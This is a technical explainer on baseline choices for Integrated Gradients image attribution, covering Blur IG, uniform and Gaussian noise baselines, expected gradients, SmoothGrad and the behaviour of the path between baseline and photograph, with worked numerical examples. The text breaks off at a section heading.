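The gradient is the same kind as in IG, except that the program computes it on a blurred image. In place of a fixed difference factor stands ∂Lᵢ/∂α, the rate at which the pixel changes with the amount of blur. Gaussian blur spreads brightness the way heat spreads through a metal plate, so it obeys the diffusion equation:

∂L/∂α = ¼ ∇²L

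The Laplacian ∇²L is a sum of second derivatives. On a pixel grid, it is roughly the sum of a pixel's four neighbours minus four times the pixel itself. It is 0 in uniform regions and has opposite signs on the two sides of an edge, so it is a standard edge detector. It responds to coarse outlines in a heavily blurred image and to fine texture in a lightly blurred one. A pixel therefore gains score at a given scale only if the image has structure there at that scale and the network's output depends on the pixel.

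Integrating the diffusion equation up to a maximum blur α_max, whose image is x′, links the two methods:

x − x′ = −¼ ∫ ∇²L dα, taken from α = 0 to α_max

The difference factor of a blurred baseline is the sum of the edge responses at all scales up to α_max. Ordinary IG multiplies the whole sum by one average gradient, while Blur IG multiplies each scale's response by the gradient at that scale. In a linear model the gradient is constant, so the two methods produce identical maps.

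### Scale results for a dog and a bridge

Because Blur IG adds up scores scale by scale, it can show how much detail a network needs. Xu and colleagues applied it to Inception-ResNet-v2, trained on ImageNet. In an image of a jackfruit, the scores at coarse scales highlighted the stem and overall shape, and those at fine scales highlighted the spiky skin.

Xu and colleagues then compared a Maltese dog with a steel arch bridge. The bridge gained most of its score between σ = 6 and σ = 3, and the dog between σ = 3 and σ = 0. Dogs and bridges appear at about the same size in this dataset's images, so the difference is not simply due to the dogs being smaller. They suggest that the network needs fine detail to tell one breed from another, whereas the outline of a bridge stays visible under more blur.

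The result also shows why one σ cannot suit every class. For straight-line IG, a baseline blurred with σ = 3 would remove most of the evidence for the Maltese, but the network would still recognise the bridge, so IG would attribute only the small part of the bridge's score that the blur removed.

These scales also explain why Blur IG emphasises outlines even when its path starts from a very strong blur. At the centre of a uniform disc with a radius of 50 pixels, nothing changes between σ = 6 and σ = 0, so the centre receives no attribution for any increase in the network's score over that range. Ordinary IG from a baseline with σ = 50 could give the centre attribution, because its difference factor of 0.61 applies along the whole path.

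Xu and colleagues acknowledge this preference and illustrate it with a photograph of a baboon. IG with a black baseline emphasised the light parts of the animal. When they used a grey-scale copy as the baseline, the difference factor contained only colour, and the map highlighted the pink face and rump. Blur IG emphasised the shape of the head and limbs.

The network may rely on an outline or a patch of texture. In a photograph of a container that the network classified as "eggnog", Blur IG highlighted the packaging label. IG with a random baseline highlighted the top of the container, as did Grad-CAM, a method that draws coarse maps from a network's later layers. Xu and colleagues found that the network classified similar containers without such a label as "water jug", which supports the Blur IG map. A printed label is full of fine detail, so in this example Blur IG's tendency to highlight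 such detail matched the network's behaviour.

Their retina photographs are harder to interpret. In one, overexposure had left a bright spot on the optic disc, where the optic nerve enters the eye. IG with a random baseline highlighted the spot and Blur IG did not. Xu and colleagues count this in favour of Blur IG. But if the spot is wide and evenly bright, Blur IG would give its interior a low score even if the network relied on it. The method suits the small, round, dark spots that are an early sign of diabetic eye disease, because they contrast sharply with the surrounding tissue.

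### Whether Blur IG works without a baseline

Xu and colleagues present Blur IG as a method that needs no baseline parameter. The user no longer picks a colour or draws noise, but the path still starts from an image, and *IG2* (2024), which proposes another path method, describes the totally blurred input as Blur IG's baseline. In theory the blur is infinite and the starting image is the photograph's average colour. In practice the user sets α_max, and Xu and colleagues advise making it large enough that the most blurred image contains no information, which is the same requirement Sundararajan and colleagues placed on the IG baseline. Completeness still holds, so the scores add up to f(x) − f(L(α_max)). If a user stopped at σ = 3, the map would leave out most of the bridge's score.

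Choosing an enormous α_max to be safe leaves few steps near the sharp photograph. Xu and colleagues' formula for computing the integral spaces its steps evenly in α, which is proportional to σ². With a maximum σ of 50 and 100 steps, the smallest nonzero blur on the path has σ = 50/√100 = 5. A single step then covers everything from σ = 5 to the sharp photograph, including the whole range in which the network recognised the Maltese. Reducing the smallest blur to σ = 0.5 would take 10,000 steps.

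The stronger argument for Blur IG is that Gaussian blur never makes a local bright peak brighter or a dark dip darker, whereas a path from a noise baseline can create peaks that the photograph does not have. Xu and colleagues infer that the blur path only destroys information. But the guarantee applies to pixel intensities, not to the network's output. If blur only removed evidence for the class, the network's confidence should rise steadily as the blur decreases. Choi and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if confidence rises at every step. Blur IG's average correlation ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 across six networks, almost the same range as ordinary IG's. Its lowest average was on the vision transformer ViT-B-16, where ordinary IG averaged 0.71.

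## The uniform-noise baseline and speckle

In a uniform baseline, every colour value x′ᵢ is drawn independently and uniformly at random from the valid range. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* proposes it to address the blurred baseline's bias toward edges. A pixel's neighbours no longer determine its baseline value, so the inside of a smooth object can receive a nonzero score, and no colour scores zero across the whole image. However, the attribution map is grainy and changes each time the program runs.

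### How one draw produces grain

If every pixel in a patch of pale sky has a value of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a gradient factor of 1, a black baseline gives each pixel a score of 0.8. A uniform-noise baseline might assign 0.1 to one pixel, which then scores 0.7, and 0.95 to its neighbour, which scores −0.15. About a fifth of the patch will score below zero, although those pixels have the same value and gradient factor as the rest.

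The difference factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ has a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.29, whatever the pixel's value. For a white pixel, the factor averages 0.5, so its standard deviation is more than half its average. For a mid-grey pixel, the factor averages 0, so the pixel's score in this patch would be entirely noise.

A noise baseline also removes one of IG's guarantees. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that IG gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role in the model and have the same value, if their baseline values are also equal. Suppose a model's output depends only on x₁ + x₂, and both inputs are 1. A black baseline gives them equal scores. With the random baseline (0.2, 0.9), IG multiplies their averaged gradients, which are equal, by differences of 0.8 and 0.1, so the first input's score is eight times the second's.

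Some grain appears with any baseline, because the gradient factor is noisy too. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) plots the gradients on a path from a black image to a photograph. The output had almost stopped changing by about α = 0.3, but the gradients stayed large for the rest of the path and could build up in the scores of individual pixels. The network's training also matters. Margeloiu and colleagues used uniform-noise baselines and obtained more coherent maps from networks trained to withstand small image changes designed to mislead them than from ordinary networks.

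In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, Goh and colleagues measured the roughness of maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They rescaled each map to its own brightest pixels, then averaged the differences between neighbouring pixels at full size and in a series of smaller, blurred copies. Replacing the zero baseline with a single noise image increased roughness by only 7% for DenseNet121 (from 1.52 to 1.62) and 2% for ResNet152 (from 1.51 to 1.54). The measure probably understates the speckle visible at full size, because the blurred copies smooth away fine grain.

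### The chance of a near miss

A pixel value's score is close to zero if its random baseline value lands near it. The chance that the two differ by less than d is 2d, because the baseline value must fall between xᵢ − d and xᵢ + d, an interval of length 2d. For a pixel value at either end of the scale, only half of that interval lies within the scale, so the chance is d.

With d = 0.05, the baseline has a 10% chance of falling within d of an interior value. In a 299 by 299 pixel image, this happens at about 8,900 pixels in each colour channel. It happens in all three channels of the same pixel with probability 0.1³, or 0.001, which gives about 90 pixels.

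Many more pixels appear dark because their channel scores cancel out. Sturmfels and colleagues sum the three channel scores before taking the absolute value and plotting it. If a pixel is mid-grey and its three gradient factors all equal 1, the sum is within 0.05 of zero about 7.5% of the time.

A black baseline gives zero attribution to black pixels, which can be concentrated in one object, such as the body of a beetle. A noise baseline scatters the zeros, and a viewer can often fill in the gaps from the surrounding pixels, so it is less likely to hide a whole object. However, a single pixel's score is a poor guide to its importance.

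### Why a second run gives a different map

A second run draws new baseline values, so the gaps and bright specks move. In the patch of sky, where the pixels differ only in their baseline values, the scores from two runs are uncorrelated.

Kapishnikov and colleagues rejected random baselines for XRAI because of this variation and because the random weighting of pixels can create spurious patterns. Fixing the random seed makes the program return the same map every time, but the map still contains the pattern of one arbitrary draw.

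Averaging scores over a region reduces the speckle without drawing more baselines. In a uniform region of 400 pixels with equal gradient factors, the random part of the average score is 20 times smaller than for a single pixel. XRAI's ranking by region would therefore suppress much of this noise. Kapishnikov and colleagues used regions because they found individual IG scores unreliable even without random baselines. In their picture of two dogs, the IG maps are grainy with every baseline they tried, including black.

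### Averaging over draws

The usual remedy is to compute maps from many noise images and average them. Averaging also treats a missing pixel as equally likely to have any valid value, rather than as having one particular value.

The direct method computes a full IG map for each of N baselines. With 50 steps per map, 20 baselines require 1,000 gradients. Erion and colleagues found a way to avoid computing a full path for every baseline. They wrote the average over baselines and the average along the path as a single expectation, called expected gradients:

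EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

Here the program draws the baseline x′ from a chosen distribution D and the position α evenly from 0 to 1. To estimate the expectation, it draws k pairs of a baseline and a position, computes one gradient for each pair and averages the results:

EGᵢ(x) ≈ (1/k) × Σⱼ (xᵢ − x′ⱼᵢ) × ∂f(x′ⱼ + αⱼ(x − x′ⱼ))/∂xᵢ, with j = 1, …, k

In this formula, x′ⱼ is the j-th baseline image and x′ⱼᵢ is its value at pixel i.

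Completeness now means that the exact scores add up to f(x) − E[f(x′)], the output for the photograph minus the mean output over all baselines. With a finite k, the sum only approximates this difference. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which applies the same estimator to bank forecasts under the name Gradient SHAP, points out that such scores no longer explain the gap between two particular runs of a model. For images, this means that the map does not describe the change from any one noise image to the photograph.

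### How many draws are enough

The error from random sampling falls with the square root of the number of draws, so halving the speckle takes four times as many draws. A linear model with a gradient of 1 for each pixel shows the scale of the problem:

| Draws | Standard deviation of a pixel's score | Compared with a white pixel's average score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.289 | 58% |
| 20 | 0.065 | 13% |
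| 100 | 0.029 | 6% |
| 500 | 0.013 | 3% |

Erion and colleagues tested convergence on synthetic tables with 60 inputs, where the scores settled after 100 to 200 samples. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 samples for their photographs. They found that, with the same number of samples, the sum of the scores approached its correct value more slowly for expected gradients than for IG with one baseline. They leave the user to decide whether avoiding blindness to a colour is worth the extra computation.

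For a fixed number of gradients, it is usually better to draw a new baseline each time than to follow a few paths in full. In the linear model, 1,000 gradients used on 20 full paths give a standard deviation of 0.065, because there are only 20 baselines. Using them on 1,000 separate baselines reduces it to 0.009. In a nonlinear network, the random choice of α also adds some error. With 50 steps per path, separate baselines still give lower variance unless the variance due to α is more than 49 times the variance due to the baseline.

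In the test by Goh and colleagues, the roughness for DenseNet121 fell from 1.62 with one noise baseline to 1.52 with five, 1.45 with ten and 1.39 with twenty. For ResNet152, it fell from 1.54 to 1.32. Five baselines were enough to match the zero baseline on DenseNet121 and beat it on ResNet152. These figures need not follow the square-root rule, because rescaling restores some of the contrast that averaging removes.

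*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) avoids random sampling by placing all the baselines on the straight line between one starting image and the photograph. The average then reduces to a single weighted path integral, which takes no more computation than ordinary IG and has an error inversely proportional to the number of steps. But the formula still multiplies each pixel's score by its difference from the starting image, so a noise starting image would leave its speckle in the map, and a black one would still give black pixels a score of zero.

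### The mid-grey limit

Even an infinite number of draws does not remove every blind spot. In a linear model, where pixel i has a constant gradient wᵢ, the average score is

E[wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)] = wᵢ(xᵢ − ½)

In a linear model, the expected IG score over uniform-noise baselines equals the score from a uniform mid-grey baseline, which is also the average of the scores from a black and a white baseline. Mid-grey pixels therefore still score 0, and averaging over hundreds of noise images gives no advantage over averaging the black and white baselines.

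Averaging absolute values would give a mid-grey pixel |wᵢ|/4 and a black or white pixel |wᵢ|/2, but the map would lose its signs and completeness, as it does with the black and white pair.

In a nonlinear network, the gradient factor Gᵢ depends on the draw, and the average score has a second term:

EGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − ½) × E[Gᵢ] − Cov(x′ᵢ, Gᵢ)

The covariance measures whether the gradient factor tends to be higher or lower when the pixel's baseline value is high. For a mid-grey pixel the first term is 0, so its score comes entirely from the second.

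The edge detector ReLU(x₂ − x₁) shows how small that term can be. For a mid-grey pixel beside a white one, (0.5, 1), the exact averages over all uniform baselines are −0.04 and 0.37, whereas a mid-grey baseline would give 0 and 0.5. Averaging gives the grey pixel a nonzero score, but it is only about a tenth the size of its neighbour's, although the output is equally sensitive to both. For a black pixel beside a white one, each scores 0.42, so averaging credits both sides of a strong contrast equally but still gives little attribution to values near the middle of the scale.

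### Noise as an unfamiliar image

Goh and colleagues object that uniform noise is as much an outlier for a trained network as a black image is, so explanations relative to noise are no more meaningful than those relative to black. They suspect that no fixed baseline can suit every photograph while staying close to the training images. Sarpong and Commey argue that the early part of the path from a zero baseline lies outside the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. They add that even the average ImageNet image, a uniform grey, can be highly atypical.

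This objection still applies after averaging. Averaging cancels the effects specific to individual draws, but every path still starts from noise, so any response the network has to noise in general remains in the average.

Myana and colleagues tested how much this matters on two networks. Their variant of IG distributes each change in the output according to the squared gradients and has no difference factor, so the baseline could affect their maps only through the images on the path. They measured the overlap between the highlighted region and the outlined object by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. Replacing the zero baseline with uniform noise reduced the overlap by 31% on the vision transformer EVA-02, from 0.132 to 0.091. On ResNet101, uniform noise raised it slightly, from 0.162 to 0.166, the best result of the twelve baselines they tried. The effect of a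 noisy path thus seems to depend on the network.

On both networks, their maps also had less pixel-level noise with the uniform baseline than with the zero baseline. This fits the explanation of speckle above, since a method that does not multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ does not copy the random baseline into its map.

A Gaussian baseline centres the noise on the input image instead of spreading it over the whole range of pixel values. Erion and colleagues used photographs from the training set as baselines instead of independent random pixels.

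## The Gaussian-noise baseline and its link to SmoothGrad

A Gaussian baseline adds an independent random number to every colour value of the photograph:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

Each εᵢ comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The difference factor is xᵢ − x′ᵢ = −εᵢ. The image at position α on the path is x + (1 − α)ε, which is the photograph with its noise partly faded out. The score is therefore

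IGᵢ = −εᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x + (1 − α)ε)/∂xᵢ dα

The difference factor no longer depends on the pixel's own value. As long as the noise stays within the valid range, black and white pixels have the same chance of a large score, so no colour automatically gets a low one. However, the difference factor also contains no information about the photograph. Only the gradient factor does, and the formula multiplies it by a random number.

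The Gaussian-noise baseline can be confused with the one Picard and colleagues call "normal", whose values are drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on 0, regardless of the image. That baseline's difference factor still contains xᵢ, so the results below do not apply to it.

### Why a single map is speckled

In a patch of sky where every pixel has a gradient factor of 1, half of the scores are positive and half are negative by chance. Gaussian noise values are also most likely to be near 0, so with σ = 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 20% of the scores fall within 0.05 of zero, twice the share for uniform noise.

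Ranking pixels by absolute score is unreliable for the same reason. If one pixel has twice the gradient factor of another, the pixel with the smaller factor still gets the higher absolute score in 30% of draws.

How a program combines the three colour channels affects how strong the speckle looks. Sturmfels and colleagues add the channel scores and then take the absolute value, while Margeloiu and colleagues take the absolute values first and then add them. If the three gradient factors are equal, the brightness of a uniform patch varies by 76% of its mean with the first method and by 44% with the second.

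Margeloiu and colleagues also compared networks trained identically except for the random seed. They found that IG maps with a Gaussian baseline differed between networks, and they attribute this to training. Plain gradient maps, which need no baseline, differed too, so training explains at least part of the variation. But a fresh noise image for each network would change the IG maps even if the networks were identical, so such a comparison needs the same noise image for every network.

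Removing the difference factor does not always help. The IG variant by Myana and colleagues omits this factor, yet on EVA-02 the overlap between the highlighted region and the object was 0.032 with a Gaussian baseline, compared with 0.091 for uniform noise and 0.097 for blur. On ResNet101, the three baselines gave similar overlaps, between 0.154 and 0.166.

### Small and large noise widths

As with a light blur, a small σ leaves the object recognisable, so the scores add up to very little. The individual scores need not be small, because positive and negative ones cancel in the sum. In a linear model with equal gradients and 299 by 299 colour pixels, the absolute scores add up to about 500 times the typical size of the signed sum.

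A small σ also brings back saturation, the problem IG was meant to solve. Every image on the path is then almost identical to the photograph, so the gradient factor is close to the plain gradient at x.

The σ that works well for SmoothGrad may be too small for a baseline. SmoothGrad needs noisy copies that still resemble the photograph, whereas a baseline needs a σ large enough to hide the object. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) recommends noise of 10% to 20% of the intensity range because it keeps the structure of the image, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses 5% to 20%.

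How much noise a given σ adds, relative to the pixel range, depends on the input scale. Sturmfels and colleagues use σ = 1 in their numerical tests, which equals the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1 but half of it if they run from −1 to 1. Margeloiu and colleagues also use σ = 1, and they divide pixel values by the standard deviation of ImageNet's colours. If they add the noise after that step, σ = 1 is less than a quarter of the original range.

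### Redrawing and clipping

Noise can push a pixel value below black or above white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such values, and reports that their share can be as high as 12.6%. Mucsányi and colleagues note that SmoothGrad's noisy copies should stay within the valid range, and Sturmfels and colleagues truncate their Gaussian baseline to that range.

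A program can keep the noisy values between 0 and 1 by redrawing or clipping. Redrawing replaces an invalid value with a new draw until one is valid. Clipping sets every value below 0 to 0 and every value above 1 to 1. Sturmfels and colleagues state that the truncated baseline approaches the uniform baseline as σ grows. This is true of redrawing, because a very wide bell curve is almost flat between 0 and 1. With clipping, nearly all values become 0 or 1, so the baseline approaches a random mix of the two.

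Both methods change the average baseline value of dark and bright pixels, because the noise can move them in only one direction. The table shows this average for a black pixel, whose value is 0:

| σ | Clipping | Redrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For a white pixel, the average baseline value is 1 minus the figure in the table, and for a mid-grey pixel it stays at 0.5. In a linear model with gradient w, clipping with σ = 0.2 therefore gives average scores of −0.08w for black, 0 for mid-grey and 0.08w for white. The average difference factor again depends on the pixel's own value, and mid-grey is again the colour that scores zero.

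Clipping also means that a single map misses some of the black in an image. Half of the noise values are negative, and at a black pixel clipping turns the resulting baseline values back into 0. Half of all black colour values therefore equal their baseline and score exactly 0, whatever σ is, and so do half of all white ones.

The table also shows that objects disappear slowly as σ increases. With σ = 1 and clipping, the baseline averages 0.68 over a white object and 0.32 over the black background around it. Individual pixels are very noisy, but a viewer could still make out a large shape.

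### What remains after averaging

Averaging over many draws of a uniform baseline removes the speckle and leaves a useful score for most colours, but averaging over Gaussian baselines can remove the score too. In a linear model without clipping, each draw gives pixel i a score of −wᵢεᵢ. Because εᵢ averages to 0, every pixel has an expected score of 0, however much the model relies on it.

Averaging over a finite number of draws leaves some noise. With 500 draws, the scores in a linear model are about 22 times smaller than with one, but each score is still wᵢ times a random number. Once rescaled for display, the map looks just as speckled as one from a single draw.

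For a nonlinear network, Stein's lemma gives the average. This result from statistics applies to Gaussian noise and any sufficiently well-behaved function h:

E[εᵢ h(ε)] = σ² E[∂h/∂εᵢ]

Here h(ε) is the gradient ∂f(x + (1 − α)ε)/∂xᵢ. Differentiating it with respect to εᵢ gives (1 − α) times the second derivative of f. Adding the minus sign and integrating over the path gives the expected score:

EGᵢ(x) = −σ² ∫₀¹ (1 − α) E[∂²f(x + (1 − α)ε)/∂xᵢ²] dα

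The average map therefore measures curvature, meaning how the gradient for a pixel changes as that pixel changes. If the photograph lies at a peak of the class probability, the output bends downwards in every direction, so the second derivatives are negative and the scores are positive. The average map still satisfies completeness.

Curvature can miss pixels that matter. The output of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ depends on both inputs but is linear in each one separately. The second derivative with respect to each input is 0, and so is each input's expected score.

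A ReLU network's output consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, so its second derivative is 0 almost everywhere, and using that in the formula would wrongly make every expected score 0. The formula still works if we replace the expectation with the second derivative of a smoothed network, whose output at x is the original network's average output over noisy copies of x. Smoothing spreads each kink into a gentle bend. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) prove in *SmoothHess* that averaging noise times gradient gives the smoothed network's second derivative.

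The edge detector ReLU(x₂ − x₁) has a kink where its two pixels are equal. Its pixels always receive the same expected score, which the table gives for noise without clipping:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output | Each pixel's score, σ = 0.2 | Each pixel's score, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black beside white (0, 1) | 1 | −0.00001 | −0.10 |
| Mid-grey beside white (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | −0.002 | −0.17 |
| White beside white (1, 1) | 0 | −0.056 | −0.28 |

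The scores are largest where there is no edge and the output is 0, because that input lies on the kink, and smallest for the strongest edge. A reader who took them as contributions to the output would rank the inputs in reverse order.

Averaging absolute scores avoids the cancellation but loses the signs and completeness. In a linear model, the average of |−wᵢεᵢ| is about 0.80σ|wᵢ|, so the map ranks pixels by |wᵢ|, the size of their effect. Sturmfels and colleagues instead average 500 signed scores and then take absolute values, so their maps combine curvature with leftover noise. This noise is strongest where the gradients are large, so it may produce some of the visible outline.

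Goh and colleagues tested SmoothTaylor, a method closely related to this average. It averages (xᵢ − zᵢ) × ∂f(z)/∂xᵢ over noisy copies z = x + ε. It takes the gradient only at the noisy end of the path, so its exact average is −σ² times the second derivative of the smoothed network. On DenseNet121, with 100 noisy copies per photograph, they replaced the highest-scoring patches with random pixels and measured the area under the class-score curve, where lower is better. With σ measured on normalised pixel values, the area was 23.45 at σ = 0.0001, fell to 21.24 at σ = 0.3 and rose to 23.54 at σ = 2.

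Goh and colleagues attribute the poor result for small σ to the flat pieces of a ReLU network. Very weak noise leaves every copy on the same piece, where the gradient is constant, so there are no different gradients to average. It also follows from the formula that, on a single flat piece, the exact average is 0 and the map consists entirely of leftover noise. This fits their roughness measure, which was highest (1.79) at σ = 0.0001, of the widths they tried.

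They also searched for the best σ for each photograph, which reduced the area to 19.55. But the search minimised the same area they reported, so some improvement was inevitable.

### How SmoothGrad differs

SmoothGrad averages the gradient itself over n noisy copies of the photograph:

SGᵢ(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ, with k = 1, …, n

Smilkov and colleagues designed SmoothGrad because gradients can fluctuate sharply. They tracked one pixel's gradient while moving from a photograph to a copy with 1% noise. The two images looked the same and the network classified every image between them correctly, but the gradient changed considerably. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies gave cleaner maps, with little visible improvement beyond 50 samples. They inspected maps for 200 photographs and judged by eye that SmoothGrad's were consistently more coherent than those of integrated gradients.

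*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that signed SmoothGrad, with enough samples, gives the gradient of the smoothed network. The averaged Gaussian baseline instead measures the smoothed network's curvature, so in a linear model it returns 0 while SmoothGrad returns wᵢ. Sarpong and Commey point out that if SmoothGrad averages absolute gradients, the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

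Sturmfels and colleagues describe expected gradients as quite similar to a version of SmoothGrad that multiplies each gradient by the noisy input, x + ε. They note that expected gradients instead multiply by ε alone and sample positions along the whole path, while SmoothGrad takes every gradient at the noisy end.

Because of the first difference, this version of SmoothGrad has a slope term that the Gaussian baseline lacks. By Stein's lemma, the average of (xᵢ + εᵢ) × ∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ is xᵢ times the slope of the smoothed network, plus σ² times its curvature. In a linear model, this average is wᵢxᵢ, which is the IG score from a zero baseline.

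Their formula for expected gradients also has a sign error. The definition multiplies the gradient by x − x′, which is −ε. Their derivation correctly states that x′ − x = ε but then substitutes +ε for x − x′. This reverses the sign of every score in the map. Their plots are unaffected because they show absolute values, but a ranking by signed score would be reversed. Goh and colleagues make the same error when they describe SmoothTaylor as a special case of SmoothGrad.

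### Why SmoothGrad maps look smooth

Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad maps are smooth because the noise is independent across pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a network can use one and ignore the rest. Independent noise disrupts this similarity, so the network can no longer rely on a single pixel from the group.

This argument has a gap, because independence alone does not guarantee a smooth map. Suppose a linear model's weights for four neighbouring pixels are 1, 0, 1 and 0. SmoothGrad returns exactly these weights at every σ, because the noise changes the images but not the weights. Noise cannot make this model use the pixels with zero weight, though it might make a nonlinear network respond to pixels that did not affect its output before.

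The noise also leaves much of the correlation in place. With a small σ, two neighbouring sky pixels still have similar values because both stay close to the original blue. A single Gaussian baseline also uses independent noise, yet its map is speckled. Smilkov and colleagues did observe that SmoothGrad helped most with objects on uniform backgrounds, where neighbouring pixels are most alike, which fits the suggestion. A direct test would compare independent noise with noise that varies smoothly across the image, at the same σ. Sturmfels and colleagues offer their explanation tentatively and report no such test.

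Fluctuating gradients provide a simpler explanation. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) shows that taking a gradient amplifies rapid variations in the output, while averaging over noise suppresses them. Suppose the output rises with a pixel's value at a steady slope of 1, but also ripples up and down by 0.01 every 0.02 units. The ripple barely affects the output, but its slope reaches 3.1 and dominates the gradient. Averaging with σ = 0.01 shrinks that slope to 0.02 and leaves the steady rise unchanged. This averaging smooths variations over a pixel's value, not between neighbouring pixels, so the map looks smoother only because its random-looking part has shrunk.

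In *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) expand SmoothGrad as a series consisting of the plain gradient and terms with higher derivatives and powers of σ. They dispute that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient, since the series has no separate smoothing term, but the higher-derivative terms do the smoothing. For the ripple, the series adds up to the plain gradient times exp(−2π²σ²/λ²), where λ is the ripple's wavelength. A Gaussian blur reduces the contrast of stripes by the same factor.

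*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) proves that if the output changes by at most L per unit of distance between images, the smoothed gradient changes by at most L/σ per unit. A larger σ therefore makes the map more stable when the photograph changes slightly, but the map then describes a network that differs more from the original. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that ReLU networks sometimes depend on single pixels, and a smooth map can hide that dependence.

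## What the network sees between baseline and image

The difference factor depends only on the photograph and the baseline. The gradient factor also depends on how the network responds to the images between them, many of which look little like ordinary photographs.

### Four ways to fade in a photograph

At position α, the image on the path is α parts photograph and 1 − α parts baseline. In the table, b is the blurred copy, n is an image of uniform noise and ε is Gaussian noise before any clipping.

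| Baseline | Image at position α | Appearance early in the path |
|---|---|---|
| Black | αx | A very dark copy of the photograph |
| Blurred | b + α(x − b) | Coarse shapes at full strength, with faint detail |
| Uniform | αx + (1 − α)n | A faint photograph under strong static |
| Gaussian | x + (1 − α)ε | A full-strength photograph under strong static |

On the path from black, each pixel brightens in proportion to its final brightness. At α = 0.1, an object of brightness 0.8 on a background of 0.3 appears as 0.08 on 0.03. On the path from a blurred copy, the broad areas of colour hardly change, while edges and texture gain contrast.

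On both noise paths, the picture emerges from static, but it emerges sooner on the Gaussian path. At α = 0.25, uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.22 and the photograph has a quarter of its normal contrast. Where the Gaussian noise is equally strong, the photograph keeps its full contrast, so the object stands out four times as clearly. The network may therefore recognise the object much earlier on the Gaussian path.

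### Where the class score rises

If the integral stops at position α, the pixel scores so far add up to the output at α minus the output at the baseline. This is completeness applied to part of the path. A plot of the output against α therefore shows how much each part of the path contributes to the total score.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adds the running sum of the scores, computed with 500 evenly spaced points, to its plot of saturation. The sum follows the output closely and rises mostly at small α, where the gradients are large. Suppose the class probability rises from 0.01 to 0.90 by α = 0.2 and ends at 0.95. The first fifth of the path then accounts for 0.89 of the total of 0.94, or 95%. With 50 evenly spaced steps, ten gradients would determine nearly all of the total.

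Converting logits to probabilities can cause some of this flattening. This happens even in a ReLU network without biases, whose logits grow in proportion to α on the path from zero. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 20 for the full photograph and the other 999 classes have logits of 0. The probability of the correct class is then 0.05 at α = 0.2, 0.75 at α = 0.4 and 0.96 at α = 0.5, so the second half of the path adds only 4% of the total.

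Logits can also flatten in ordinary networks. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) plots a logit along the path and divides the curve into a decision region, where the logit changes rapidly, and a saturation region, where it barely changes. In the paper's example, the gradients at α = 0.02 alone give an explanation that the paper describes as excellent, and it proposes concentrating the computation in the decision region. This assessment is a visual judgement about one photograph, so it doesn't show that α = 0.02 is a good choice elsewhere.

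The position of the decision region depends on the baseline, and a path from a lightly blurred copy of the image may contain no decision region.

### New bright and dark spots

Xu and colleagues follow a path backwards, from the photograph to the baseline, and ask whether it can add features as well as remove them. If it can, part of the change in the class score may come from something that is not in the photograph. They take their test from scale-space theory, the study of images at successive levels of blur.

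The test concerns local extrema, points brighter or darker than everything immediately around them. Under the causality axiom, a local maximum must not become brighter and a local minimum must not become darker as the change to the image increases. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the function x² + 1, where x is now a position and the function's value is the brightness. Its only minimum is at x = 0, where the brightness is 1.

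Blurring the function x² + 1 with a kernel of width σ turns it into x² + 1 + σ². This raises the minimum, so blur meets the requirement that existing extrema not get stronger. Darkening turns the function into α(x² + 1), which lowers the minimum from 1 to α. It creates no new extremum but strengthens the existing one. Mixing in noise adds new peaks and dips, so it fails even the weaker requirement that no new extrema appear.

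The objection to darkening is weaker than it sounds, because the area around the minimum darkens faster than the minimum does. At a distance of 1 from the minimum, the difference in brightness shrinks from 1 to α, so the dark spot becomes harder to see.

Noise baselines cause a larger change. In an image of independent noise, each pixel has a one in nine chance of being brighter than its eight neighbours, so a 299 by 299 pixel image contains about 9,900 local maxima per colour channel, and as many minima. In a patch of even sky, the mixture at position α is a constant plus a fainter copy of the noise, so these maxima and minima stay in the same places until they vanish at α = 1.

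*Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* (Lindeberg, 2023) states that blur never increases the number of local extrema in a one-dimensional signal. In higher dimensions, including images, blur is only guaranteed not to strengthen existing extrema. A new peak can appear when a narrow bright ridge connects a low hill to a higher one, because blur lowers the ridge faster than the hills and can leave the low hill as a separate peak.

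The argument supports Blur Integrated Gradients, whose path consists of blurred images, but not ordinary IG from a blurred baseline. The straight path mixes a sharp image with a blurred one, and the mixture can contain extrema that neither has. For example, a wide grey object might have a brightness of 0.8 and a one-pixel rim of 0.9, against black. If the blur has σ = 10, the half-and-half mixture has a brightness of about 0.79 well inside the object, 0.63 next to the rim and 0.66 at the rim. The dark line beside the rim is new, because the brightness rises at the rim in the sharp image and falls steadily towards the black in the blurred one.

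### The starfish and the lemon

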